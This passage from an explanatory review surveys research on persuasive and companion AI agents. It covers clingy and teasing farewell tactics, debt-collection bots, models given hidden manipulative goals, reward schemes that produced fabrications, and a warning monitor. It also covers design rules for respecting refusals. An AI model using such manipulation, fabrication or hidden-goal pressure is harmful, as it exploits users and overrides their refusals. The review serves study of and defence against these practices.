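Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's claim that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 with the neutral goodbye to 3.60 when the agent hinted at "one more thing". That tactic also added 82 seconds. Part of its advantage comes from the wording, because a person who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to stay and usually has to reply, while a neutral goodbye needs no answer.

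Much of the extra conversation was people trying to leave. In the sample of 250, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to go. About 43% were polite, and they were just as polite after the message about grabbing their arm, with one offering to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less patient, and one answered Jessie's plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". An app that measures success by messages or minutes would count these replies as engagement.

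Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped to explain why they stayed for the "one more thing". Anger was associated with more messages and words but not with more time, which suggests short bursts of complaint. This is consistent with reactance, although here people said more before they left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. Guilt might still work on people who have known a companion for longer, since few people feel responsible for one they met 15 minutes ago.

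A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" message with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The message kept people chatting longer in both cases, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. People who received it were more curious but didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did.

The main weakness of both experiments is that the participants had not decided to leave. They said goodbye because they were following instructions, and they had already earned their basic pay. A lonely person who has talked to the same AI companion every night for a year might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore its appeals to stay.

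### What it cost the app

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one short exchange in which a user says they are heading off and an invented company's companion replies. They then rated the company. Compared with a neutral reply, the clingy and coercive messages raised people's wish to stop using the app by 24 and 28 points on a 100-point scale, and made people more willing to criticize it to others. Support for suing the company rose from 17 to 37 points after the coercive message, and to 31 after the clingy one.

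The "one more thing" message held people longest but had no significant effect on any of these ratings. People rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't hold this one against the company. These results show that people noticed something, although De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such tactics may prolong use without being noticed. A 2026 summary of the research, the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, adds that curiosity was less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they perceived an intent to manipulate.

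Complaints are therefore a poor safeguard for a developer to rely on. Users would probably complain about a companion that begs or threatens, but not about one that teases. A team that compared versions by how many extra minutes users stayed, and checked that cancellations hadn't risen, might well choose the teasing version.

The evidence that these tactics backfire in the long run is weaker than the evidence that they keep people talking longer. The ratings came from people who had read one message from an app they didn't use, and what people say they would do often differs from what they do. Nobody tracked real users to see whether those who encountered these tactics quit the app sooner. Some reactions were still strong. After the first experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that Jessie's farewell was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her.

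### A machine that asks for money

Paying a debt demands more of a person than talking for an extra minute. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both human and automated callers between 2021 and 2023. The automated caller had an easily recognizable synthetic voice. It sorted each borrower's replies into seven categories and answered from a script.

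The script put a good deal of pressure on borrowers. The program asked for payment within two hours or, if the borrower wanted longer, by the end of the day. It warned of more calls, late fees and damage to the borrower's credit record, and it could mention contacting their "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues. It might tell a borrower with no money to ask family or friends for a loan. In one sample script, the caller tells a borrower in hospital that it is sorry and then asks them to pay now, a reply that, unlike a warning about late fees, gives the borrower no useful information.

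Each month, the lender took a random 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) and gave half of them to human callers from the start. The machine handled the other half from the second through the fifth day overdue, and then human callers took over. Choi and colleagues compared 147,424 cases in which the borrower was overdue for the second time. The table shows how much of the overdue amount the lender had collected, counting later payments slightly less.

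| Days overdue | Machine first, then people | People throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% |

Human callers closed most of the gap within days of taking over, but a small difference remained a year later. Borrowers who had first dealt with the machine also missed their next payment more often, in 62.7% of cases compared with 60.4% for the others, and there was still a smaller gap at the twelfth payment.

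Promises may explain part of the difference. On the first call they answered, 44% of borrowers called by the machine promised to pay, compared with 65% of those called by a human. Of those who promised, 34% paid the same day after talking to the machine and 54% after talking to a human, even though a promise to a human could be for the following day and the machine only counted promises to pay that day. People may feel less bound by a promise to a program, but those who make promises to machines may also differ from those who make them to people.

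These results don't mean that pressure fails, because both groups of borrowers were under pressure and the human callers often applied more of it. They called more often, and before April 2022 they were much more likely to call a borrower's relatives or colleagues in the first few days. The lender then stopped both kinds of caller from contacting relatives or colleagues before the fifth day. The machine's shortfall by day 4 fell from 13.3 to 9.4 percentage points, which suggests that these calls had been part of the human advantage, though other things may also have changed over that time. The experiment shows that machines were worse at pressing people, but it can't show how much pressing achieved, because no comparison group received only a gentle reminder.

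The cause of the lasting damage is also hard to identify. It could be the pressure, the borrower's dislike of talking to a machine, or a less effective first contact, whether by human or machine. To test the last possibility, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced person, and found that they paid slightly less at first but soon caught up. However, their initial shortfalls were only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with almost 9 for borrowers called by the machine, so a human caller as ineffective as the machine might leave the same damage.

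Today's language models can respond to far more than seven kinds of reply, and a better voice might make promises feel more binding. In the study, improving the program's speech recognition and understanding raised early collections a little but did not noticeably reduce the long-term losses. A persuasive current model could improve both, or it could collect more at first and leave borrowers angrier, and the experiment is too old to show which.

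### Does more manipulation bring more success?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied how manipulative an agent was. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. Most then discussed the topic for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side.

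In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive or invent facts. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and could act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus of about $3. The charities and funds were fictitious, but participants believed their money was at stake.

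In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it had only a hidden goal. The more frequent manipulation did not make the model significantly better at changing people's minds about policy or getting them to act. With or without that request, the model changed more opinions than the cards did.

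The results on other topics were mixed. On investing, the manipulative version was better than the other version at strengthening a preference for a fund that people already favored, but no better at reversing a preference or getting people to invest their bonus. On supplements, it reversed more preferences. In general, how often the model tried to manipulate people was a poor predictor of how often it succeeded. A tester therefore can't estimate the effect on users by counting manipulative tactics in a transcript, and a developer can't assume that manipulation improves sales.

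People were also less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. Reactance might explain the first result, but the model may also have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues present these links as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

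Both versions of the model used more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real people. The researchers think simulated and real participants behave differently, so a test with simulated users could overstate how much manipulation customers will face.

The comparison still lacks an important case, because both versions had a hidden goal and neither simply stopped when the person disagreed. Participants also had to complete five turns, so the experiments measured how people responded to one-sided argument, not whether accepting a refusal would have put the model at a disadvantage.

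### Knowing that it is a machine

People may resist pressure more easily when they know it comes from a program. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues that tested this with sales calls offering borrowers an attractive loan renewal. The automated caller sold as well as proficient human callers when it did not reveal that it was a machine. When it revealed this at the start of the call, its success rate fell by 80%, and customers rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

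This gives a seller an obvious reason to hide that the caller is a machine, but it doesn't make hiding it acceptable. Some of the customers who said yes would apparently have said no if they had known a machine was calling. The researchers described the offer as a good one, so disclosure may also have led some people to turn down something that would have helped them.

People can also discount a machine that disagrees with them. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reprints the University of Michigan's account of an experiment with 482 American adults. They chose what to do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and a chatbot then either supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made participants more confident. A challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence, but those who were challenged saw the chatbot as more like a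 machine and less able to understand emotions, and were less interested in using AI for such conversations again.

A single challenge is much milder than a sales pitch, and these dilemmas had no right answer. Still, an agent that argues with a refusal could lose the user's goodwill without changing their mind. This is a problem for developers because users can react the same way when a chatbot has good reason to disagree. Someone about to send their savings to a fraudster needs to hear an objection, but may think less of the chatbot for raising it.

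### Who is most exposed

The people who are pressed most are not necessarily the ones it affects most. In the debt study, the lender left debts of 300 yuan or less to the machine almost permanently, because automated calls were cheap and human callers cost too much for such small sums. If a borrower still hadn't paid, the machine kept calling almost twice a day for a year, which could mean around 700 calls about $42 or less. Human callers eased off much sooner.

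Among these small debts, the machine's shortfall after a year was largest for borrowers with poor credit scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that people with good scores mainly need a reminder, while people with poor scores find it harder to pay and need more persuasion. Many of the latter may not have had the money. If so, more effective pressure would collect more from the people who could least afford it, and this would count as an improvement in an evaluation based only on repayment.

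There is less evidence on who gives in. Participants in India differed from those in the United States and the United Kingdom on nearly every measure in the DeepMind experiments. They were more likely to act in the policy and health tasks, even though their existing opinions strengthened less often. Results from one country are therefore a poor guide to another. None of the experiments focused on people in distress or on teenagers, who make up a large share of companion users according to De Freitas and colleagues. The farewell results suggest that polite people are also at some risk, because a program can use each polite reply as another chance to press them.

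### What sales and bargaining studies would need to measure

Joshi and colleagues list 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots, including pressured selling, teasers and bait-and-switch offers. They took the patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, and describe the effects on chatbot users as hypothetical. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to look for, but not for predicting how a shop's customers will react. It is also broad enough to include a chatbot that asks for room dimensions before recommending furniture, which is often just helpful.

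None of the experiments described here tested the comparison that would be most useful to a shop. Researchers would need to randomly assign real customers who have just refused an offer to an agent that stops, one that asks once more, or one that keeps pressing. They would then count purchases, returns and complaints, and measure how much the customers spent over the following year. For bargaining, they would need to know whether the other party kept to the deal and was willing to negotiate again. Luo and colleagues studied real sales, but they varied whether the caller disclosed that it was a machine, not how hard it pressed.

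The later measurements could easily reverse the result. Suppose asking again sells three more $90 warranties for every hundred customers who refused the first time. The shop takes in an extra $270 that day and would call the change a success. But if the second request also leads one of those hundred customers to buy their next $900 washing machine elsewhere, the shop loses more in sales than it gained, and the agent's sales figures won't include that loss.

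## Training and prompting a system to press less

Developers have tried to make persuasive agents gentler by changing the reward, the order of the agent's moves, its prompt, or the checks on what it claims. These changes generally made agents more likable, smoother or more truthful, and rarely made them much less successful. But none of the tests measured how often an agent asked again after a refusal, so it is unclear whether the agents pressed less or were just more pleasant when they pressed.

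### Rewarding empathy and politeness

The 2023 survey that named the problem of aggressiveness refers readers to two papers from one research group in Patna, India. *Empathetic Persuasion* (Samad, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) trained a charity fundraising chatbot to show empathy, and *PEPDS* (Mishra, Samad and colleagues, 2022) added politeness. Both started with a language model trained to imitate the PersuasionForGood conversations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. At each step, the model writes two possible replies to a real conversation, and the reward depends mostly on how closely each resembles what the human fundraiser wrote at that point.

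| Part of the reward | Weight in Samad and colleagues | Weight in Mishra and colleagues | What it is meant to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.55 | 0.3 | The same emotion as the human's reply, out of 23 |
| Persuasion | 0.25 | 0.3 | The same persuasion strategy, out of 11 |
| Politeness | – | 0.2 | The same politeness strategy, out of three |
| Coherence | 0.1 | 0.1 | Similar words and meaning to the human's reply |
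| Variety | 0.1 | 0.1 | Few words in common with the program's previous message |

The three politeness strategies are being friendly, avoiding imposing on the user, and hinting.

Neither reward depends on whether anyone donates, so these programs lack the direct incentive to wear users down that many later systems have. But the rewards also don't depend on how users react. The programs learn to sound like people who were trying to raise money, and guilt receives the same reward as caring if that is the emotion the human expressed.

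The reward for variety looks like a protection against pushiness, but it compares only the words of two consecutive messages. An agent could follow "Would you like to donate?" with "Could you spare a dollar for these children?" and lose almost nothing. (The formula printed in both papers actually adds the overlap to the reward, which would encourage repetition, although the text describes it as a penalty.)

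Samad and colleagues chose their weights by perplexity, not user feedback. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, and the combinations they tried scored between 11.25 and 11.32. The heavy weight on emotion therefore rests on a tiny difference in a measure that has little to do with how users feel.

Mishra and colleagues also added a second model that rewrites any reply a classifier labels unempathetic. This raised the share of replies that counted as empathetic from 67% to 78%. Politeness improved less clearly. The program used the same politeness strategy as the human 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the three strategies at random.

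Both teams report more donations. Twenty people talked to the empathetic system, which had a donation rate of 68%, compared with 61% for an earlier system trained with reinforcement learning and 50% for the model without that training. Three employees of the research group evaluated 40 conversations with the polite system, which had a rate of 67%, or 64% without the rewriting step. However, the samples are tiny, and the two papers give identical scores for the older systems despite using different evaluators, so probably nobody retested those systems.

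Neither team measured whether users felt pressed, but one published conversation suggests that some might have. In it, a user of the polite system says twice that they aren't sure about donating. The second time, the program asks, "Do you really care about children?" The user replies that they do and soon agrees to give 50 cents. The conversation received the highest possible ratings for persuasiveness and politeness, and 4 out of 5 for empathy. The transcript shows no rewritten version of the question, so the classifier presumably labeled it empathetic.

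The polite system still looks better than one of the older systems it was meant to improve on. In another published conversation, that older system asks six times whether the user knows about this charity or children's charities in general. When the user says goodbye, it replies, "I will ask you again later."

### Later rewards for politeness

These two systems are now outdated, since they used the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and current models can write a courteous message without special training. But researchers still use the same basic method of adding politeness or empathy to a reward for skillful persuasion.

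In 2025, Priya, Chigrupaatii and colleagues, in *GENTEEL-NEGOTIATOR*, applied it to bargaining over travel packages and electronics, using a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Two of their seven rewards concern politeness. One grows as the agent's reply becomes more polite than the user's last message, and the other is highest when the reply is about as polite as the user's next message. Both have a multiplier that shrinks as the conversation goes on:

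multiplier = cos(π/2 × *m*/*M*)

where *m* is the current turn and *M* is the maximum number of turns. The multiplier is 0.71 halfway through, 0.38 after three-quarters of the turns, and zero at the end.

Priya and colleagues reason that respect and formality matter most early in a conversation, and that a friendlier, more personal manner suits later turns. But refusals usually accumulate late in the conversation, when the politeness reward does little to restrain the agent. The reward also depends on how polite the reply is compared with the user's last message, so an equally polite reply earns more after a curt "no" than after a courteous one. The agent can therefore be less polite to an annoyed user and still earn the same reward.

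Human evaluators rated the agent's bargaining at 4.55 out of 5 for travel and 4.65 for electronics, compared with 3.15 and 3.32 for the same Llama model with ordinary training. They also rated the agent's outcomes as fairer, at 4.78 compared with 3.01 for travel and 4.45 compared with 3.09 for electronics. The fairness ratings are encouraging because pressure tends to produce lopsided deals. But the two systems differ in much more than politeness, and the evaluators did not rate pressure.

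The approach has spread to other settings. Priya and Ekbal (2026) reward an agent that supports therapy clients for politeness and empathy in *Facilitating Early Maladaptive Schema–Guided Polite and Empathetic Psychotherapeutic Support*. Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) work on emotionally intelligent negotiation in *prisma*. *PersuaRL* (2026) penalizes an insurance agent for repeating words from its previous message. A model judge also rewards the agent for being persuasive, negotiating well and engaging the user, which a pushy agent might do.

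Other recent work focuses on training agents to change the listener's mind. *ToMAP* (2025) mainly rewards increases in the listener's agreement, with smaller rewards for formatting and quality. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a change in belief at every turn. Its simulated listeners resist for different reasons, including reactance, and the paper treats each kind of resistance as needing a different strategy. Simulating these kinds of resistance is more realistic, but in the case of reactance it also trains the agent to overcome a reaction that should often make it back off.

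### Rewarding the user's interests

A more direct method is to reward the agent for respecting the user's interests or penalize it for harmful tactics. I-Pro's reward for user satisfaction was an early example, and several newer papers go further.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* gives the most useful evidence for someone building a persuasive agent. After training with a reward based only on changing a listener's belief, two small Qwen3 models used over 25% more misaligned strategies and more than four times as many fabrications per game. The same pattern appeared in persuasion tasks they had not trained on. The researchers tried several remedies and got the best balance of persuasiveness and good conduct by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean examples, and a penalty for misaligned strategies.

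A developer could copy that combination, but would have to make the penalty cover repeated requests, which may contain no fabrication or other obvious trick. A deduction for each request after a refusal, as in the earlier calculation about Dana, penalizes the repetition itself, however polite the wording.

*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives advice and emotional support. It writes several possible replies and picks one using a score that rises with helpfulness and support for the user's autonomy and falls with dependency and coercion. When evaluated with the same kind of score, it scored 0.25 higher than a model trained on example replies and 0.07 higher than one trained on people's preferences, while remaining about as supportive. Some of that gain is almost automatic, because the system chooses replies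 that score well on this kind of measure. The system also isn't selling anything, so the experiment doesn't show what sales a shop might lose by using this method.

Zeng et al. imposed a penalty when a donor changed their mind. This reduced the number of simulated users who took back their agreement, but that alone doesn't show that the agent obtained fewer reluctant promises.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) proposes having reward models penalize manipulative cues and letting users adjust an agent's assertiveness. An assertiveness setting would suit someone who wants a strict exercise coach, but a customer asking about a late parcel is unlikely to look for one.

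### Answering the user before persuading again

In *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022) changed the order of the agent's moves so that their system, RAP, responds to what the user has said before it resumes its case for donating.

One component sorts each message from the user. If the message contains a question about the charity, RAP finds the most similar question in its training conversations and reuses its answer. If the message is a remark, the social chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 writes a response. Another component then adds the next persuasive appeal to the response, and RAP sends both together. The appeals follow a planned order, starting with a greeting and some questions, moving through facts, emotions and a personal story, and ending with a request for a donation and a goodbye.

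RAP's response can change the wording of the next appeal, but RAP has no step that cancels the remaining appeals when the user refuses. If Dana asked where her money would go and then said she didn't want to donate, RAP might answer the question well and still continue with a story about a generous friend.

Chen and colleagues tested RAP on 108 students from a class on language technology. They randomly assigned each student to RAP or to a system that made the appeals without the separate responses, and each student wrote seven to ten messages. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

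| Measure | Appeals only | RAP | Statistically clear at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per user message | 3.70 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Competent | 2.53 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Confident | 3.35 | 3.72 | Yes |
| Friendly | 3.16 | 3.39 | No |
| Persuasive | 2.63 | 2.72 | No |
| Dishonest | 2.14 | 1.91 | No |
| Increased my intention to donate | 3.00 | 3.19 | No |

Some users were pleasantly surprised when RAP acknowledged their remarks, while users of the other system complained that it ignored their questions. One asked who founded the charity and was told that it was an international organization. RAP did not detectably reduce willingness to donate, although 108 people are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

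Longer messages are harder to interpret. People may write more because they are interested, but the companion-app experiment found that they also write more when trying to leave. Chen and colleagues didn't ask whether users felt free to refuse.

RAP also depends on responding well to the user. When one user mentioned the war in Ukraine, BlenderBot produced nothing that passed its safety filter, so the persuasive component responded alone. It talked about conflicts in other countries and about making a donation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could seem dismissive or tone-deaf. A safer design would drop the appeal whenever the agent can't respond properly to the user.

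### Asking the model to think before it steers

Prompts are easier to change than rewards or system design. *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds. With a standard prompt, the model gets the conversation and the goal and writes a reply. With the second kind, it also gets a set of possible actions, such as topics or bargaining moves, and chooses one before replying. With the third, called ProCoT, it writes out its reasoning about the conversation and the goal before choosing an action.

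In the target-guided test, a model had up to eight turns to steer a simulated user to the target. The table compares the standard prompt with ProCoT, each with one worked example. People rated the coherence of whole conversations from 0 to 2.

| Model and target | Reached the target | Average turns | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, easy | 96.3% → 95.9% | 2.42 → 2.63 | 0.97 → 1.20 |
| ChatGPT, hard | 93.5% → 92.1% | 2.28 → 2.47 | 0.84 → 1.14 |
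| Vicuna, easy | 62.7% → 72.3% | 2.83 → 3.55 | 1.37 → 1.57 |
| Vicuna, hard | 65.0% → 59.8% | 2.90 → 3.81 | 1.20 → 1.35 |

ProCoT made conversations more coherent in all four cases. It barely lowered ChatGPT's success rate, while Vicuna, a smaller open model, succeeded more often on easy targets and less often on hard ones. Something other than reasoning may have made ChatGPT more coherent, because the second prompt produced almost the same coherence (1.24 and 1.12). But that prompt also lowered ChatGPT's success rate to 90.7% and 86.2%, so the reasoning apparently helped mainly by letting ChatGPT be more coherent without missing the target.

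ChatGPT's topic changes were still more aggressive than Deng and colleagues wanted. It still reached the target in about two and a half turns, and its conversations were less coherent than those of TopKG, an older system that scored 1.42 on easy targets and 1.21 on hard ones, though TopKG reached far fewer targets. These results are for models from early 2023, so they are weak evidence of how abruptly a current model would change the subject.

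The same prompt, ProCoT, made ChatGPT a tougher negotiator. Deng and colleagues had it play a seller and measured its price on a scale from the buyer's target (0) to the listing price (1). The average rose from 0.48 with the standard prompt to 0.54 with ProCoT. For a $275 television whose buyer hoped to pay $192, that would raise the asking price from about $232 to $237. Bargaining harder isn't misconduct, and with the standard prompt ChatGPT had accepted offers too quickly. But the result shows that asking a model to plan makes it better at pursuing whatever goal it has. A developer who wants restraint has to ask for it, as with the CogManip instruction to respect the user's autonomy.

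### Making persuasive claims true

In *Beyond Persuasion*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop film recommenders from misleading people. One system, for example, recommended *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy. Their method, PC-CRS, requires no training and has two stages.

In the first, a language model receives facts about a film from a trusted source and picks one of six strategies that use them:

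- explaining why the film fits the user's taste
- evoking emotion through the plot
- stressing the benefits of watching it
- citing facts such as awards
- citing ratings or reviews
- opening with a strong fact and building on it.

In the second stage, the model lists the claims in its draft and compares them with the facts about the film. It does this without seeing the conversation, so the user's wishes don't influence the check. If it finds a false claim, it rewrites the draft and may check it once more.

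Qin and colleagues tested PC-CRS with simulated users on two standard datasets. GPT-4 rated the credibility of its explanations at 4.15 and 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.87 and 3.85 for the best competing systems. On average, credibility was 8.17% higher and persuasiveness 5.07% higher. People's ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4's, at 0.59 for the wish to watch a film and 0.62 for credibility.

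The persuasiveness score needs some care. GPT-4 rated its wish to watch a film after seeing only the title (*a*), after reading the recommendation (*b*), and after reading the full facts (*c*). The score is

persuasiveness = 1 − (*c* − *b*) / (*c* − *a*)

If the rating is 2 before the recommendation, 3 after it and 4 once the facts are known, the score is 0.5, because the recommendation created half the interest that the facts justify. If the recommendation instead raises the rating to 5, the score is 1.5. The formula can therefore reward overselling, so it matters that Qin and colleagues measured credibility separately.

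When Qin and colleagues put explanations with middling credibility through more rounds of checking, credibility rose, but persuasiveness sometimes fell. The model often corrected a false claim by deleting it, which left less to say in the film's favor. A salesperson who stops inventing benefits would also have less to say and would lose some sales, but the business shouldn't have made those sales.

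Their analysis of a competing system also helps explain why agents mislead people. The system's less credible explanations were closer to the user's words and further from the facts about the film. If someone says they like funny films, a system may exaggerate the humor in a thriller to please them. Being responsive to the user can therefore lead an agent to say false things.

A charity could use the same kind of check on its fundraising agent. The check would catch an invented sponsor if it had access to the charity's records, and it could remove any claim by the agent to have children or to have donated. It would not stop the agent from making the same true appeal five times.

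### Does politeness remove pressure or hide it?

A serious objection to using politeness and empathy as remedies for pressure is that researchers added them to make persuasion more successful. Mishra and colleagues argue that even compelling arguments can fail, and that the right tone can make a message more persuasive and keep people engaged for longer. *Effect of politeness strategies in dialogue on negotiation outcomes* (2021) describes politeness as "tactical phrasing" that communicates a demand without threatening the other person's "face", or social standing. On that description, politeness changes how a demand feels without removing it.

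The rewriting step in the *PEPDS* system shows how this can happen. When one user says they still have to think about donating, the original reply is "Have you ever donated to any charities before?" The rewritten reply is kinder, beginning with "That is understandable", but it then asks essentially the same question and gives the user no more time to think.

Still, politeness isn't always superficial. Telling someone they can give any amount, including nothing, reminds them that they can refuse. Controlling language also causes reactance, so an agent that avoids it may irritate people less. But irritation also helps people notice pressure and leave. In the companion-app study, the teasing message kept people longest and provoked very little irritation.

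Politeness could raise donation rates either by making people comfortable enough to consider the request or by making it harder for them to refuse, so higher rates don't show which is happening. A better experiment would give real users one of two agents that make the same requests at the same points, one in plain language and the other politely. If politeness only hides pressure, people who first refused the polite agent would give in more often than those who refused the plain one, and more of them would cancel if later given an easy way to. If politeness makes people freer, they would find it easier to keep refusing the polite agent, and those who agreed would be no more likely to cancel.

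That experiment would test the effect of the wording. To find out whether training for politeness also changes what an agent does, researchers would need to let the agents choose their own moves and count the requests each one makes after a refusal. If the training had changed only an agent's wording, the agent would ask as often as before.

None of the studies of empathetic or polite agents described here reports either result. Samad's and Mishra's teams could easily obtain the second by counting the requests in conversations they already have. Chen and colleagues came closest to the first by asking real users about honesty and persuasiveness, but their two systems differed in more than tone, and users had to write at least seven messages before they could finish.

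*LLM Wardens* (2026) tests a second model that watches a conversation and warns the user about signs of manipulation, but can't block messages or see the agent's private reasoning. Without warnings, agents with a hidden manipulative goal succeeded in more than 60% of their conversations with real users. Warnings lowered that success rate by 35.0 percentage points, but lowered the rate for benign agents by only 8.6 points.

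A developer could run a polite sales agent with and without a second model that warns customers when the agent is pressuring them. A large fall in sales with the warnings would suggest that the agent had relied on tactics that customers reject once someone points them out. A small fall would be weaker evidence of good conduct, because the second model might miss courteous pressure, and people can give in to repeated requests even when they know what the agent is doing.

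## Choosing what the system does after a refusal

A designer has to decide before launch what counts as a "no" and what the agent may do after one. Without such instructions, a model with a sales target is likely to treat unclear cases as permission to continue. A sensible default for sales and fundraising is for the agent to answer questions, make at most one changed offer to someone who objects or hesitates, and drop the subject once someone clearly refuses. Support for this default comes mostly from argument and from rules in related fields, because experiments so far have not tested it directly.

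### Seven kinds of resistance

Dutt and colleagues labeled resistance using seven categories, which are a useful starting list. They also tested, in 530 of the charity conversations, whether people who used each kind of resistance more often were less likely to donate. A positive number in the table means they were less likely, and only the two starred results are statistically significant. The third column gives suggestions for designers that are not part of the research.

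| Category | Example from a reluctant donor | Suggested response | Link to not donating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information inquiry | "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" | Answer | 0.18* |
| Source derogation | "My money probably won't go to the right place" | Give evidence, if there is any | 0.04 |
| Counterargument | "There are other people who are richer" | Reply once at most | −0.01 |
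| Personal choice | "I prefer to volunteer my time" | Accept it, or say how to volunteer | 0.15 |
| Self-pity | "I have my own children" | Accept it, or make one smaller offer | 0.10 |
| Hesitance | "I might have to wait until my check arrives" | Leave the offer open | 0.34 |
| Self-assertion | "Not today" | Stop | 0.84* |

When someone asks for information, the agent needs to supply a fact. It can also answer an objection that a fact or different terms could resolve. Evidence about the charity's spending, for example, might satisfy someone who doubts where the money goes. A preference for volunteering isn't a factual mistake the agent can correct, and people often give a personal reason to soften a refusal that is already final. Someone who hesitates hasn't decided yet, but also hasn't asked the agent for help deciding. "Not today" rules out another request in this chat, but perhaps not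 one next year.

The figure for self-assertion means that each flat refusal multiplied the odds of not donating by about 2.3 (*e*^0.843), assuming that the analysis used simple counts. That would raise a 50% chance of not donating to 70%. Some people who refuse therefore still donate. But participants had to stay for at least ten turns, so some of these donations may have resulted from pressure, which makes them weaker evidence for continuing to ask after a refusal.

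People who asked more questions were also less likely to donate. Dutt and colleagues suggest that some use the answers to resist. For example, they learn where the money goes and then say they would rather help children in their own country. An agent trained only to increase donations could learn to avoid such questions. It should answer them anyway, because a donor who says no after hearing the truth has made an informed decision.

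The categories mean something different in bargaining. There, hesitance includes "would you be willing to take $50 for it?", which invites a reply, and self-assertion includes "That is way too little". Buyers who hesitated more tended to pay higher prices, and more assertive buyers tended to pay less. A rule that stops a charity agent at the first self-assertion would therefore stop a bargaining agent much too soon.

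### How a program misses a refusal

Dutt and colleagues trained a program, ResPer, to label each message using the conversation so far. Its average F1 score across the labels was 0.56 for charity conversations and 0.66 for bargaining ones, where 1 is perfect. Using the earlier messages raised the charity score by 0.036. People who labeled the same conversations agreed fairly well (about 0.79 on a scale that adjusts for chance), so the categories are reasonably clear.

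Charity was harder partly because 82% of the messages showed no resistance and fewer than 1% were flat refusals. If the two people in each conversation wrote equally often, the collection contains about 90 flat refusals, which is very few to learn from.

The direction of ResPer's mistakes matters more than its average score. Most often, it labeled resistance as no resistance. In the charity conversations, it also labeled flat refusals as personal reasons, which an agent might answer with a smaller offer. Either mistake would lead an agent to press someone who had already decided.

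A current language model would probably do much better than this 2021 program, but a good average score could still hide missed refusals. A tester should measure the share of clear refusals that the system catches. An agent that catches 95% of them would miss 500 out of 10,000. It might catch the user's next refusal, but people tend to repeat themselves, and a system that missed "I'm all set" once may well miss it again.

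The list also has no category for leaving. Dutt and colleagues explain that people doing a task must keep pursuing its goal, so they mostly show avoidance by hesitating. Real customers can close the window, ignore the offer or write "I only want to change my address", so a designer needs to add these responses to the list.

### Which mistake is worse?

If an agent stops too early, a charity may lose a gift from someone who only wanted to know how it spends its money. The user can lose too, for example if a borrower never hears that smaller payments are available. But this mistake is often easy to repair. The agent can say once where to find the offer, and anyone interested can come back to it.

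An agent that keeps pressing someone who has already decided wastes their time and may get them to make a payment they didn't want to make. It can also anger them, as happened in the companion-app experiments. The user can't undo the experience, and the business may never hear about it. So when it's unclear whether a user has refused, the system should assume they have, as long as they can easily return to the offer.

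The exception is when the user would lose something they don't know about. If a borrower says "not now" an hour before a late fee applies, the agent should mention the fee once, so that the borrower knows about it if they still refuse.

### Five ways to respond

The agent can answer the person and make no further appeal. This suits questions and factual objections, and a person who is convinced can say so. The students who tested Chen and colleagues' fundraising system liked being answered, but the system always went on to another appeal, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if it had stopped.

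When someone refuses and names an obstacle, such as a borrower who can pay $40 but not $100, the system can make one changed offer that addresses the obstacle. This gives the person something new to decide about. The argument for this rests on what firm persuasion means, not on experimental results. The system should make only one such offer, because otherwise it could go from $10 to $8 to $6 and call each a new proposal. If the person says "I don't want to donate", the system shouldn't make another offer, even a changed one.

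Asking permission to continue, as in "Would you like to hear about a cheaper plan?", lets the user decline without discussing money, but it is also another request. It makes most sense when the agent can't tell whether the user has refused, and no sense after a clear no. None of the experiments described so far tested whether people feel freer when an agent asks permission first.

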